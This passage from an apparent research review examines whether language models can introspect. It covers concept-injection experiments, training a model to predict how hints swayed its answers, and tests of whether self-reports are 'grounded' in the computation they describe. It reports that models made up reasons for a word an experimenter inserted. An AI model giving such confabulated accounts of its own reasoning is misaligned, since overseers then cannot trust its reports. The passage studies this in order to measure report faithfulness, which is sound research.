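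Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the list test because the experimenter asks the model about something it has already done. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the experimenter replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If the experimenter had injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply, the model was more likely to say the word was intended. Injecting the concept after the reply had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as the visible text.

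The model also made up reasons why bread had come to mind. A list of conditions could also draw on a real internal record and still contain made-up details. A list that a model could copy from its visible solution would not count as introspection under Lindsey's definition or that of Song, Lederman and colleagues.

These results are only weak evidence that a model can list its premises. To detect an injected concept, the model has to notice something out of place. In a word problem, every condition is an ordinary part of the text, and the model has to separate the conditions it used to reach the answer from those it only read. A closer test would start with a model that had silently used D. The experimenter would change its stored activations to resemble those from using B, leave the text unchanged and ask for the list. If it changed from 2 and 5 to 1, 3 and 5, the list would depend on an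 internal record of the route.

### Training models to report what influenced them

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* includes an experiment closer to the list test. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and what it became. They trained a copy of the model to predict both results from the original question and hint.

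After training, the copy was completely right on 83.4% of new questions, compared with 8.9% for an untrained Qwen3-8B. The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached 58.1%. The researchers take the copy's higher score as evidence of privileged access.

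The question in this experiment is almost the same as the one that defines the influential set, I. To apply the training to word problems, a researcher could alter each condition, record the new answer and train the model to predict it. Unlike training on AwarenessBench's score, this would reward the model for naming condition 2 when D had produced the answer.

Judging a full list of conditions would be harder, however. Each question in the experiment had one hint and a single-letter answer, and the model wrote no reasoning. If a model judged each of ten conditions correctly 83.4% of the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole list right about 16% of the time.

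The training also doesn't require the model to remember anything. The trained copy could simulate how it would answer without the hint, as Binder and colleagues suggest their models did, and so miss what happened in an unusual run. The researchers acknowledge that the copy is no longer quite the model whose answers it explains.

### Do the answer and the report share a cause?

A model's report can be accurate even if it doesn't come from the process it describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report "grounded" if the process it describes helped cause it. They looked for signs of grounding inside the network.

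Their experiment builds on the study by Plunkett and colleagues in which models learned to make choices for imaginary people. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters but never trained it to report the characters' preferences. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports of how it weighed each attribute had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

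To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the training's effects from one layer after another. The results suggested that the network now stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. The researchers then took a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences accurately and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available early enough for later layers to put it into words.

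Next, they trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter that made similar choices. For each model, they estimated how much every trained part contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of estimates had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. This is evidence that accurate reports and choices tend to share a cause. However, the two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure can't reliably show whether an individual model's reports are grounded.

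As in Plunkett and colleagues' study, the reports describe lasting preferences rather than a single solution. A tester could still use the method by finding the parts of the network that carry D into the answer and checking whether they also lead the model to list condition 2.

Even a strong overlap wouldn't rule out that the model analysed the problem again, because a second analysis may use the same parts of the network as the first. To check, the tester would have to change only the activations left over from the original solution and see whether the list changes too.
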